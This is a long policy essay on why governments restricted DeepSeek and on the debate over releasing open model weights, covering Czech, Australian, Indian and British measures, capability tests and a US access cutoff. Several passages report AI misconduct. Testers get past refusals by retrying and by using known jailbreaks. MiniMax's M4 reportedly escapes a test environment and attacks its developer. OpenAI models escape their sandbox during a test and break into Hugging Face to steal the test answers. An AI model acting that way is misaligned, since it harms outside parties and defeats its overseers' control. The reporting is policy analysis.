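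Suppose a deputy minister in Prague uses DeepSeek to prepare for a trade negotiation and later asks it about her drinking. DeepSeek stores both conversations in China. If Chinese intelligence wants them, the company must cooperate and keep quiet about it, so neither she nor her ministry will find out. NÚKIB explicitly raises the possibility of blackmail and advises people in senior positions to consider avoiding DeepSeek even on personal devices.

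The 2021 rules also mean that if DeepSeek's engineers find a vulnerability in their own app, Chinese state security may learn of it before foreign users can protect themselves.

China's foreign ministry rejects this argument. It responded to the Australian ban by saying that China has never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, eWeek reported. That assurance covers only illegal collection and storage, while NÚKIB's complaint is about what Chinese law makes compulsory. The stronger objection to NÚKIB's case is that its published reasons include no instance of DeepSeek giving a user's data to an intelligence service. The agency says it also drew on classified information, which outsiders can't check.

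The next five paragraphs, on ties to the state, are the weakest. NÚKIB notes that the Chinese state can hold special shares in private companies and that Party organisations work inside them. It adds that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a symposium hosted by China's premier, that one of his professors held patents on driving autonomous vehicles across battlefields, and that the company's offices are in technology districts the state supports. Most successful Chinese technology companies could probably produce a similar list. These ties show that the state takes an interest in DeepSeek, but they are weak evidence that it controls the company.

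NÚKIB and three Czech intelligence services concluded that APT31, a hacking group linked to China's Ministry of State Security, had been attacking an unclassified network of the Czech foreign ministry since 2022. Based on these attacks and China's laws, NÚKIB judged it "highly likely" that China would use DeepSeek's products for intelligence work.

China had been breaking into a Czech ministry for three years, so it seems reasonable to expect it to use a much easier route to similar information through DeepSeek. The laws alone would not support this inference, because many states have broad powers that they never use against Czechia. The inference is about the Chinese government's intentions and does not depend on bad faith by DeepSeek.

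NÚKIB's warning lists ten countries and territories that had acted against DeepSeek by 4 April 2025. NÚKIB argues that such a varied group can't share a prejudice, so the risk must be objective. That conclusion is too hasty, because Italy's order rested mostly on ordinary breaches of privacy law, and South Korea had let the app back into the stores more than two months before the warning came out. Governments also copy one another. When Belgium banned DeepSeek from federal offices in September 2025, its minister cited similar restrictions elsewhere, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Minister for Government Modernisation adopted banning use of DeepSeek AI system*.

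The largest group of paragraphs, ten in all, deals with flaws in the mobile app and the data it collects. NÚKIB found signs that the app passed data to Huawei, China Mobile and ByteDance. One of NÚKIB's partners reported that data also went to servers in Russia run by a Chinese company, Zhejiang Taobao.

Other problems come from poor engineering. The iPhone version turns off a built-in protection that stops apps from sending data unencrypted. When it does encrypt data, it uses 3DES, an outdated method, and stores the keys in the app's code. Anyone who takes the app apart can find a key and use it to read intercepted data. The app also reuses values that should be new and unpredictable for every message, which makes the encryption easier to break.

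DeepSeek's Android app doesn't properly check that it is connected to DeepSeek's server, so a thief who controls the Wi-Fi in a café could impersonate the server and collect passwords. Another weakness, StrandHogg, lets a malicious app on the same phone show a fake login screen. A third, Janus, lets an attacker add malware to the app's installation file without breaking the digital signature that is supposed to prove nobody has changed it.

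These flaws matter even to a user who trusts Beijing completely, because ordinary criminals can exploit them. They are also easier to verify than Chinese intentions. But DeepSeek could fix them all in an update. If they were the only reason for restricting the app, the sensible order would be to avoid it until DeepSeek fixed them, much as Australia told its agencies to patch their Cisco equipment. NÚKIB's high rating rests mainly on the combination of sensitive data, poor security and Chinese law, and an update would not change the law.

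Two more paragraphs cover the website and the API. NÚKIB worries that officials may use DeepSeek without knowing it, through another company's software that sends their text to China.

One paragraph of NÚKIB's warning describes the chatbot's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and its pro-Beijing answers on Taiwan. NÚKIB introduces this as "beyond the justification for this warning". It evidently did not consider propaganda a cybersecurity threat in the legal sense, though it did take the censorship as evidence that Beijing influences the company.

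The remaining paragraphs set out the legal basis, the threat level and advice to the public. None of the 34 paragraphs discusses a third party who uses DeepSeek's model to harm someone else. The technical part often mentions attackers, but they are stealing from the app's users. Czech law lets NÚKIB warn of any cybersecurity threat, presumably including criminals who use AI to break into hospitals. But telling hospitals to keep DeepSeek off their computers would not stop those criminals.

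### India, Britain and later extensions

India's finance ministry warned its staff about American as well as Chinese AI tools. On 29 January 2025 it advised them to avoid tools "such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek etc." on office devices because they put confidential government data at risk. The ministry's concern was about hosted services in general. India's technology minister meanwhile suggested that DeepSeek's open models could run on Indian servers after security checks.

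Britain issued no general ban. Its National Cyber Security Centre called the use of DeepSeek a "personal choice" for the public, but warned that what people type goes to China and falls under Chinese law. Departments may not put classified or sensitive data into unvetted tools from any country. Christakis and Raj report that the Department for Work and Pensions allowed some use of language models on its devices but expressly barred DeepSeek. The British and Australian governments broadly agreed on the facts about Chinese law, but Britain relied mostly on rules about what officials may type.

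Elsewhere, governments have tended to widen their rules from DeepSeek to whole classes of product. In April 2025, Queensland replaced its separate DeepSeek and TikTok policies with its *Restricted applications, products and web services policy* (2025). In September, a further *Warning* from Czechia's NÚKIB (2025) covered any transfer of system or user data to China and the remote administration of equipment from there. In October, Foster ordered Australian government bodies to remove everything on a standing "Deny List", citing "foreign interference, espionage and sabotage", according to Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025). Taiwan's amended cybersecurity law, which took effect on 1 December, includes a formal procedure for reviewing dangerous products, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *資通安全網路月報* (2025).

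These changes make it easier to act against the next Chinese app, but none of them adds a test of what a model enables people to do.

The original bans remained in force into 2026. Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026) still listed the Australian and Czech measures in January. The DeepSeek direction also remains on the Australian department's list, which now includes a Cisco direction from February 2026.

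The following table compares the reasons that each body gave publicly.

| Country | Instrument | Stated reason | Misuse of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Direction 001-2025, February 2025 | Heavy data collection; a foreign government's power over the data | No |
| Taiwan | Digital ministry's restriction, early 2025 | Chinese product; data sent abroad; leaks | No |
| Taiwan | Cyber institute's advice on the downloadable model, February 2025 | Weak safeguards; bias and censorship | Yes |
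| Taiwan | National Security Bureau's inspection, November 2025 | Data collection; Chinese law; propaganda | Yes, as a lesser concern |
| Canada | Chief information officer's advice, February 2025 | Collection and retention of personal information | No |
| South Korea | Intelligence service's warning, February 2025 | Excessive data collection; Chinese servers | No |
| Czechia | NÚKIB's warning and government ban, July 2025 | Chinese law; espionage; data collection; app flaws | No |
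| India | Finance ministry's memo, January 2025 | Confidentiality, for all AI tools | No |
| Britain | Guidance, with no general ban | Data goes to China and falls under Chinese law | No |

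## The objection to open release whatever the country of origin

Governments banned DeepSeek mostly to protect its users. The objection to open release is that users might harm other people with a model, and it would apply to R1 whatever country had developed it.

### The argument

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, states the argument compactly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The argument has four premises.

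A company cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. Publishing by mistake is therefore harder to correct than withholding by mistake, since the company can still release a model it has withheld. How much this difference matters depends on what anyone would learn during the delay and what everyone else would lose by waiting, so it doesn't show that a company should never publish.

Users can remove an open model's safeguards. AISI describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights, and the filters around a hosted service don't come with the download.

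Nobody can monitor a private copy or cut off its user. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. A small gang will probably rent access instead from a company that could monitor its use, though the gang can choose the host with the fewest checks. A state or a rich criminal group can buy the hardware. So the premise is strictly true only of people who run the model themselves, and they probably include the most dangerous ones.

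Finally, open models match the abilities of closed ones after some months. If they didn't, the other premises would matter little, because the models beyond anyone's control would always be weak ones. AISI treats the delay as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix their systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

AISI concludes that open release "creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" for models with dangerous capabilities. Developers can't recall a small, harmless model either, but people don't object to its release. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how capable the open models are and what those capabilities let people do.

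### Who holds this view

The version of this objection with the widest scientific backing is in the International AI Safety Reports, written by a large international group led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The first full report, in January 2025, noted that nobody can roll back every copy of a published model and said that a release should be judged by its marginal risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) repeats that published weights cannot be recalled, and adds that their safeguards are easier to remove and that people can use them without being monitored. IISD, a Canadian research institute, summarizes the result as misuse that is "harder to prevent and trace". Bengio and colleagues also recognize that open weights have real benefits, especially for people who could never afford to train such a model.

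None of this amounts to a call for a ban. The *Second key update* page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says that the reports make no specific policy recommendations. It also lists the Australian contributors, including Liming Zhu of CSIRO, the national science agency, who sat on the expert advisory panel, and Good Ancestors Policy, which contributed to the November 2025 update. Contributors do not necessarily endorse every sentence, so their involvement is weaker evidence of Australian support for the objection than Bengio is of Canadian support. In Taiwan, the National Institute of Cyber Security accepted part of the argument when it warned that DeepSeek's downloadable model had no safety filter, but it hoped for better open models rather than fewer of them.

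*Beyond the binary*, by the European think tank CFG, warns that once open models are released "they cannot be contained", though it rejects a simple choice between open and closed. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, calls for testing all highly capable models and argues that "any safety regime that works for domestic models should work for Chinese ones".

The best-known complaint about DeepSeek in particular came from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, an American AI company that doesn't publish the weights of its main models. In February 2025 he told the ChinaTalk podcast that Anthropic had tested whether models would give out information relevant to biological weapons that is hard to find in textbooks or through Google. He said DeepSeek's model did worse than any other the company had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". People who repeated the remark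 tended to leave out his statement that he did not think the models were dangerous in this way yet, though they might be soon.

Amodei didn't say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested, or how. His remark deserves some caution because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he had argued the month before for tighter controls on chip exports to China. It was also about missing refusals, a different problem from open weights. DeepSeek could have added refusals to its app within days, but not to the copies people had already downloaded.

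Others conflated the two issues more thoroughly. In *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, published in early 2025, three researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS cited a test by the technology company Cisco in which DeepSeek failed to block a single harmful prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o blocked 86% and Google's Gemini 64%. The researchers argued that open release made this worse because users could alter the safety mechanisms. They then described DeepSeek as a tool of Chinese espionage and recommended banning it under the law Congress had passed to deal with TikTok. Such a ban might have addressed the espionage, but it would have done very little to stop a criminal who already had the weights.

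People who study or work in China's AI industry have similar worries. The policy researcher Mark Witzke told the *South China Morning Post* that China might find its most advanced models "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form" (Shen, 2026). In July 2025, CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) for safety and put nine in its medium-risk category and only four in a lower one, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

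### How far behind the open models are

Estimates of the lag run from about three months to about eight, and they differ because they measure different things.

Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The difference in ability was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. People often confuse this gap with the one between countries. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

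The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 looked about two months behind the American leaders. CAISI chose its own nine benchmarks in advance, including two whose questions weren't public. Across the nine, V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

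CAISI's scale can express the eight-month gap as a difference in success rates. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that equals 50% when ability matches difficulty and approaches 100% as ability increases. On the published scale, every 200 points triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, scored 1260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

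Public benchmarks probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that private tests can make open models look worse than they are, because testers often use third-party hosts to keep their questions secret, and a host may set the model up badly.

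A lag measured in months also doesn't show how far ahead the leading models are. yaroslavvb (2026) calculates in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model that was only 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used there, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a closed model, scored 60 at the time.

### Cyberattacks

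The best public evidence on dangerous skills concerns hacking. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest would suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest require an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. In AISI's tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag behind closed models had been six to ten months.

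AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to work through 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the leaders even when new.

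Safeguards hardly slowed the testers down. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but they got past this by trying a few more times. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5. An attacker could therefore make about seventy attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, and so could tolerate many failures, although more attempts don't help when the model is incapable of a necessary step.

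Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, then produced a stronger open model, Kimi K3. The British and American institutes tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's self-imposed deadline for releasing the weights. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the best closed models finish it in six or seven.

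UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Real networks are often harder to attack than the simulated one used in the tests, which has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route through that its designers left deliberately.

K3 looked much less impressive at writing exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into a break-in. The testers used 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, with credit for partial progress. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while K3 achieved it on none.

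The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but the public versions have those safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, and Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed reports. K3 may therefore be more useful to someone planning a crime, even though it is the weaker model.

These results are already old. In July, AISI warned that it could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that two closed models had made in April. One of those was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Anthropic released it only to selected organisations. In December the Chinese company MiniMax announced M4, the new flagship in a series with open weights. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying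 release of parameters* that MiniMax found M4 could discover serious unknown flaws in widely used software, escape from a closed test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version and plans to offer them separately to a few Chinese research institutions. The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a state newspaper keen to show Chinese firms as responsible, and MiniMax ran the tests itself, so they don't show how M4 compares with Mythos. But M4 came eight months after Mythos, which fits the lag estimates rather well.

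### Biology

There is much less public evidence about Chinese open models and biological weapons. AISI warns that its cyber results can't support conclusions about other skills, and CAISI found that V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by much more in hacking than in science. On hard hacking challenges, V4 scored an estimated 32%, against 71% for GPT-5.5. On FrontierScience, a set of expert-level problems in physics, chemistry and biology, it scored 74% against GPT-5.5's 79%, and slightly beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6. But FrontierScience tests general science, and a high score doesn't mean that a model could guide someone through making a pathogen.

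Another kind of test measures which questions a model will answer. For *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio put biology questions to 52 open and closed models from ten developers. Some were questions that a public chatbot ought to decline, and 144 were harmless ones that it ought to answer. The models' scores on the questions they should decline spanned more than 90 percentage points. A spread that wide implies that refusal depends largely on what the developer chose to train the model to do, and users can undo that training in an open-weight model.

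The debate about chatbots also tends to leave out specialised biological models, such as those that help to design proteins, and nobody in government proposed banning these from official phones. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of Bengio and colleagues' findings by the British think tank BISI, 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open source. Only 3% of 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards.

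### The reply that a release adds little

People who favour open release can accept most of this and still object that the marginal risk is small, because attackers already have other sources of help. These include closed models, whose safeguards can also be bypassed. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. If a new release adds almost nothing to what attackers already have, it matters little that nobody can recall it.

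The fact that safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed is a weaker argument for open release than it looks, because the provider of a hosted service can see repeated attempts, close the account and fix the weakness for everyone. The provider can't see or limit attempts on a private copy.

The best experimental support for the reply comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. Participants received training only in safety and in how to use AI models. They had to find their own protocols and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant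 ones.

Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. This comes very close to measuring marginal risk directly, because the baseline is what a novice could already do using Google and YouTube.

AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

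The results hinted at a modest benefit. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

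The trial is good evidence against the claim that any chatbot of 2025 could turn a student into a bioweapon maker. But only nine people in total finished the core sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. On the main result alone, the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between.

The trial also tested only closed models from mid-2025, so it provides no direct evidence about later ones. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, so open models had roughly reached the level of those in the trial by spring 2026, and the trial's reassuring result applies to open models up to about then. Since then, models have improved at the things that held the participants back. In 2026 SecureBio tested a model before its release and found that it beat every other model the organisation had tested on the Virology Capabilities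 Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. It is unknown whether that would help a student doing laboratory work, because good test scores hadn't translated into much help in the 2025 trial.

The other gap is that nobody has run a trial of this kind on experts. A trained virologist doesn't need help growing cells, but might benefit from help that novices can't use at all. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that AI agents can "raise the ceiling" by letting experts test and refine far more designs than before. It also suggests that general-purpose AI could help people remove the safeguards from open biological models. If either claim is right, the people to worry about are few and already dangerous, and a trial with undergraduates would not detect the effect. So far, GovAI's case rests on early examples.

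The reply is harder to defend when it comes to hacking. Kimi K3 could finish a simulated attack on a company without human help, which the best previous open model could not do. The institutes measured this added capability, but not how many more real attacks would follow. That depends on how many criminals lack the skill now and how well their targets defend themselves.

The marginal test also has a flaw when people apply it to one release after another. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release passes because it adds little to what is already available. After ten releases, the total increase in danger is large, though no one approved an increase of that size.

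DeepSeek has now built the test into its own rules. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy that sorts its unreleased models into three tiers, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, a model weaker than the best existing open one can be released after a safety assessment. A model that matches or beats it needs further risk analysis, protective measures and the approval of a new ethics committee. If the model also matches the best closed ones, DeepSeek may publish the weights only after documenting a sufficient margin of safety. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) adds that the company must test every candidate without the safeguards of its hosted service, because other people could run the model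 without them.

DeepSeek's policy keeps open release as the default, though it accepts most of the argument against it. The middle tier partly addresses the problem of small steps, since every model that advances the open frontier gets extra scrutiny. But the standard still rises with each release, including competitors' releases. If Moonshot releases a model recklessly, a DeepSeek model that would have needed the committee's approval the week before may no longer need it. The committee's members come from DeepSeek's own management, security, legal and product teams, and outside experts join only when necessary.

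## The case for leaving weights open, Chinese ones included

Some supporters of open release reject both objections. They point out that a downloaded copy of R1 sends nothing to Hangzhou, so a government that distrusts DeepSeek can block the app and keep the model. They also argue that restricting capable models mostly hurts people who obey the rules, because hospitals, researchers and countries that can't train their own models lose a useful tool while attackers find another one. On this view, the sensible response to R1 was to download the weights and run them domestically, as India's government proposed ten days after the release.

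### India hosts the model itself

On 30 January 2025, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that India would soon host DeepSeek's model on Indian servers, as it had done with Meta's Llama. The finance ministry had warned its staff about ChatGPT and DeepSeek the day before. According to Telangana Today's *Indian servers to soon host Chinese AI platform DeepSeek* (2025), Vaishnaw said this could be done with anything open-source, "so data privacy parameters can be addressed".

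India was already wary of Chinese software. It had banned more than 300 Chinese apps, as the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, points out. The two policies are consistent if the worry is who receives the data.

Private companies took up the idea. In February the data-centre firm Yotta launched myShakti, a chatbot that ran a DeepSeek model on 128 Nvidia H100 chips in Yotta's own data centre, according to Outlook Business' *Hiranandani's Yotta starts AI chatbot by deploying DeepSeek on Indian servers*. Krutrim, part of the company behind India's largest ride-hailing app, also hosted a version.

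The China Media Project compared Yotta's and Krutrim's versions of DeepSeek with the unmodified models. Yotta seemed to have changed nothing. Its chatbot described China's human rights record in Xinjiang as "one of significant achievement and progress", and sometimes repeated Beijing's position on Demchok, a Himalayan area that India also claims. Krutrim's adapted version called the border disputed and answered sensitive questions about China in detail, but it refused to answer any questions about India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, including who he was.

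Hosting the model in India could keep Indian users' data there, but the weights still reflected Beijing's opinions. Supporters of open release can fairly reply that Krutrim was able to change those opinions only because it had the weights. The example is awkward for them, though, because Krutrim also used that freedom to add Indian censorship. Nor would hosting a copy in India reassure someone worried about misuse, since it does nothing about the copies elsewhere.

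### Inspection and price

Anyone who has downloaded a model can test it without asking the developer. The American institute CAISI did this with DeepSeek's models in 2025. According to Christakis, CAISI ran the weights itself and tried 17 well-known jailbreaks. The models complied with 94% to 100% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 5% to 12% for American models. DeepSeek couldn't stop CAISI from running the tests or publishing the results. It also couldn't quietly alter the copy being tested, as the provider of a hosted service could.

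Testing might never reveal a backdoor, because nobody can read a model's billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code. A more serious problem is that if outsiders find a dangerous ability only after the developer has published the weights, they can warn people but can't undo the release. Outsiders can also test models whose weights aren't public. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights, and Anthropic let both governments probe the safeguards of its closed model Fable 5 for weeks before launch. The benefits of inspection are therefore a good argument for giving outside testers early access, and a weaker one for publishing everything. However, early access lets the developer choose the testers, and it is unlikely to choose, for example, a university in Nairobi.

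Open weights can also lower prices. When anyone can host a model, hosts compete, and Taboga observes that the price then depends on the cost of renting chips rather than on what one seller decides to charge. In 2026 it cost $712 to run a standard set of benchmarks on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $5,631 on Fable 5. But open models are not always cheaper than closed ones. Kimi K3 cost $2,437, only 29% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Grok 4.5, a closed model from the American company xAI, cost $640, less than either GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

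Price matters most in poor countries. Christakis and Raj quote Bright Simons of Imani, a Ghanaian think tank, who says Africans can't afford very expensive alternatives to open source, "so you have to go to [Meta's] Llama or Chinese options". They also report Microsoft's estimates that DeepSeek has 18% of the market in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe. These figures give the case for open weights limited support, because Christakis and Raj attribute DeepSeek's spread partly to its free chatbot, which comes preloaded on some Chinese phones, and people who use that chatbot send their data to China.

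The reply based on the models' origin comes from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who says Chinese AI companies receive state subsidies and can "basically undercut American companies based on price". Microsoft sells competing products, but the worry that Beijing is paying for influence is reasonable. That worry applies less to downloaded weights than to a hosted service, because customers who have downloaded a model keep it if the subsidy ends. The reply based on capability is that low prices also help attackers. AISI ran a simulated network attack with DeepSeek's V4-Pro for about a dollar.

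### The foreign off-switch

On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, but its other models stayed available.

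In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It had reviewed a demonstration and said that it exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

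Americans lost access too because AI companies can estimate where a user is but have no effective way to check citizenship, according to *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* (Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot, 2026).

Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). That was unlikely to reassure anyone abroad. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

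The episode gave supporters of open weights their best argument. An Australian hospital running an open-weight model on its own machines on 12 June would still have had the same model on 13 June, whatever the US or Chinese government ordered.

Many Australians drew a similar conclusion. Hyland-Wood and colleagues at the Queensland University of Technology called for AI that no single government could cut off, "built on open foundations". They cited Apertus, an open model that Switzerland released in 2025. *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, argued that once AI runs government services, "a foreign off-switch becomes a vulnerability". It called for Australia to build its own model and pointed to Mistral, a French company known for its open-weight models. None of these proposals relied on Chinese models, though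 using one would have been the quickest way to get a strong open model.

The best reply is Merchant's (2026) *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney. Merchant accepts that the directive exposed a real danger but doubts that open weights fix it. Open models trail the best closed ones, and Australia would depend on foreign developers to keep publishing new versions. Merchant warns that these developers may have little reason to give away their most powerful systems as great-power rivalry grows. Merchant considers China an unrealistic supplier for Australia's most important uses, and thinks that even A$5 billion would buy only a second-rate Australian model. The report recommends that Australia bargain for guaranteed access to American models by offering things the United States wants, such as gallium and land for data centres.

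Merchant is right about contests with an opponent. If attackers have a model that finds flaws in Australian power stations, defenders with a weaker model may miss some of them. But most public bodies use AI for work like summarising case notes, where a model a few months behind the best would be good enough. They need an open model only as a backup for when their usual service stops.

Unlike a spare, access won by bargaining can also be withdrawn. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* argues that leverage counts for little once a government uses its sovereign authority, because access then disappears all at once. Merchant hopes closer ties would make such a decision too damaging for Washington. Perhaps they would, but the June directive applied to citizens of every American ally.

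The spare does have to be ready in advance, so the hospital needs chips, staff who can run the model, and a host that Washington can't also give orders to. Merchant notes that the Australian government's own AI platform runs on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, so putting an open model there would leave an American company in control of the machines. The supply of new models isn't guaranteed either, since MiniMax held back some of M4's capabilities in December. The June outage was also a mild test, because it lasted less than three weeks and customers could switch to Anthropic's older models.

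People who worry about misuse see a benefit in the supplier's ability to cut off access. A supplier that can cut off a hospital can also cut off a ransomware gang, and nobody can release open weights that stay available only to the hospital. Anthropic itself said governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process, which it thought Washington had not followed. The disagreement is largely about whether a country has more to fear from its supplier's government or from criminals with the same model. The answer can differ between a model that summarises case notes and one that can take over a company network.

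### A break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. It left a log of more than 17,000 actions.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff first tried to analyse that log with leading closed models through commercial APIs. The work meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log weren't sent outside the company.

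This is a strong case for open weights because it combines several of the arguments. The model was Chinese, but no data went to China. It was available at once, and no supplier could refuse the job. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before they need it. (Its business depends on open models, so it had an interest in telling the story, but the details are specific and unflattering to its own security.)

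Keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The company didn't know at first whether the attacker had used a jailbroken hosted model or an open one. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had reduced their refusals for the test and left out the filters it uses in public. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that isolated them, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

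The case doesn't settle the wider argument. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Closed developers could also help vetted defenders without an open release, by giving them a version with fewer refusals. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. This would help in a future attack only if the victim had joined before the break-in and was willing to send its evidence to an outside company. In this case, that company might have been the one whose models had broken in.

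Defenders who aren't on anyone's list of approved users still need a model they can use, and GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the log after an attack. But reading a log is easier than carrying out an attack, so this case supports publishing models at about GLM-5.2's level and leaves open whether anyone should publish much stronger ones.

### Who gains from the restrictions

China's government says that governments restricting DeepSeek are using security as a pretext. On 6 February 2025, after the first bans, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused governments of "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicizing trade and technology, according to Global Times' *China has never demanded enterprises collect data illegally*.

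The charge grew stronger in October 2026, when the United States barred its civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products, including other companies' products developed with its models. Zhang (2026) reports in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, an article in the same state-run newspaper, that China's commerce ministry called the ban an abuse of administrative power "to suppress Chinese enterprises". Zhang also cites CNBC figures showing that Chinese models had handled at least 30% of American companies' text on OpenRouter every week since early February. If those figures are right, restrictions that protect American developers would raise costs for many American customers.

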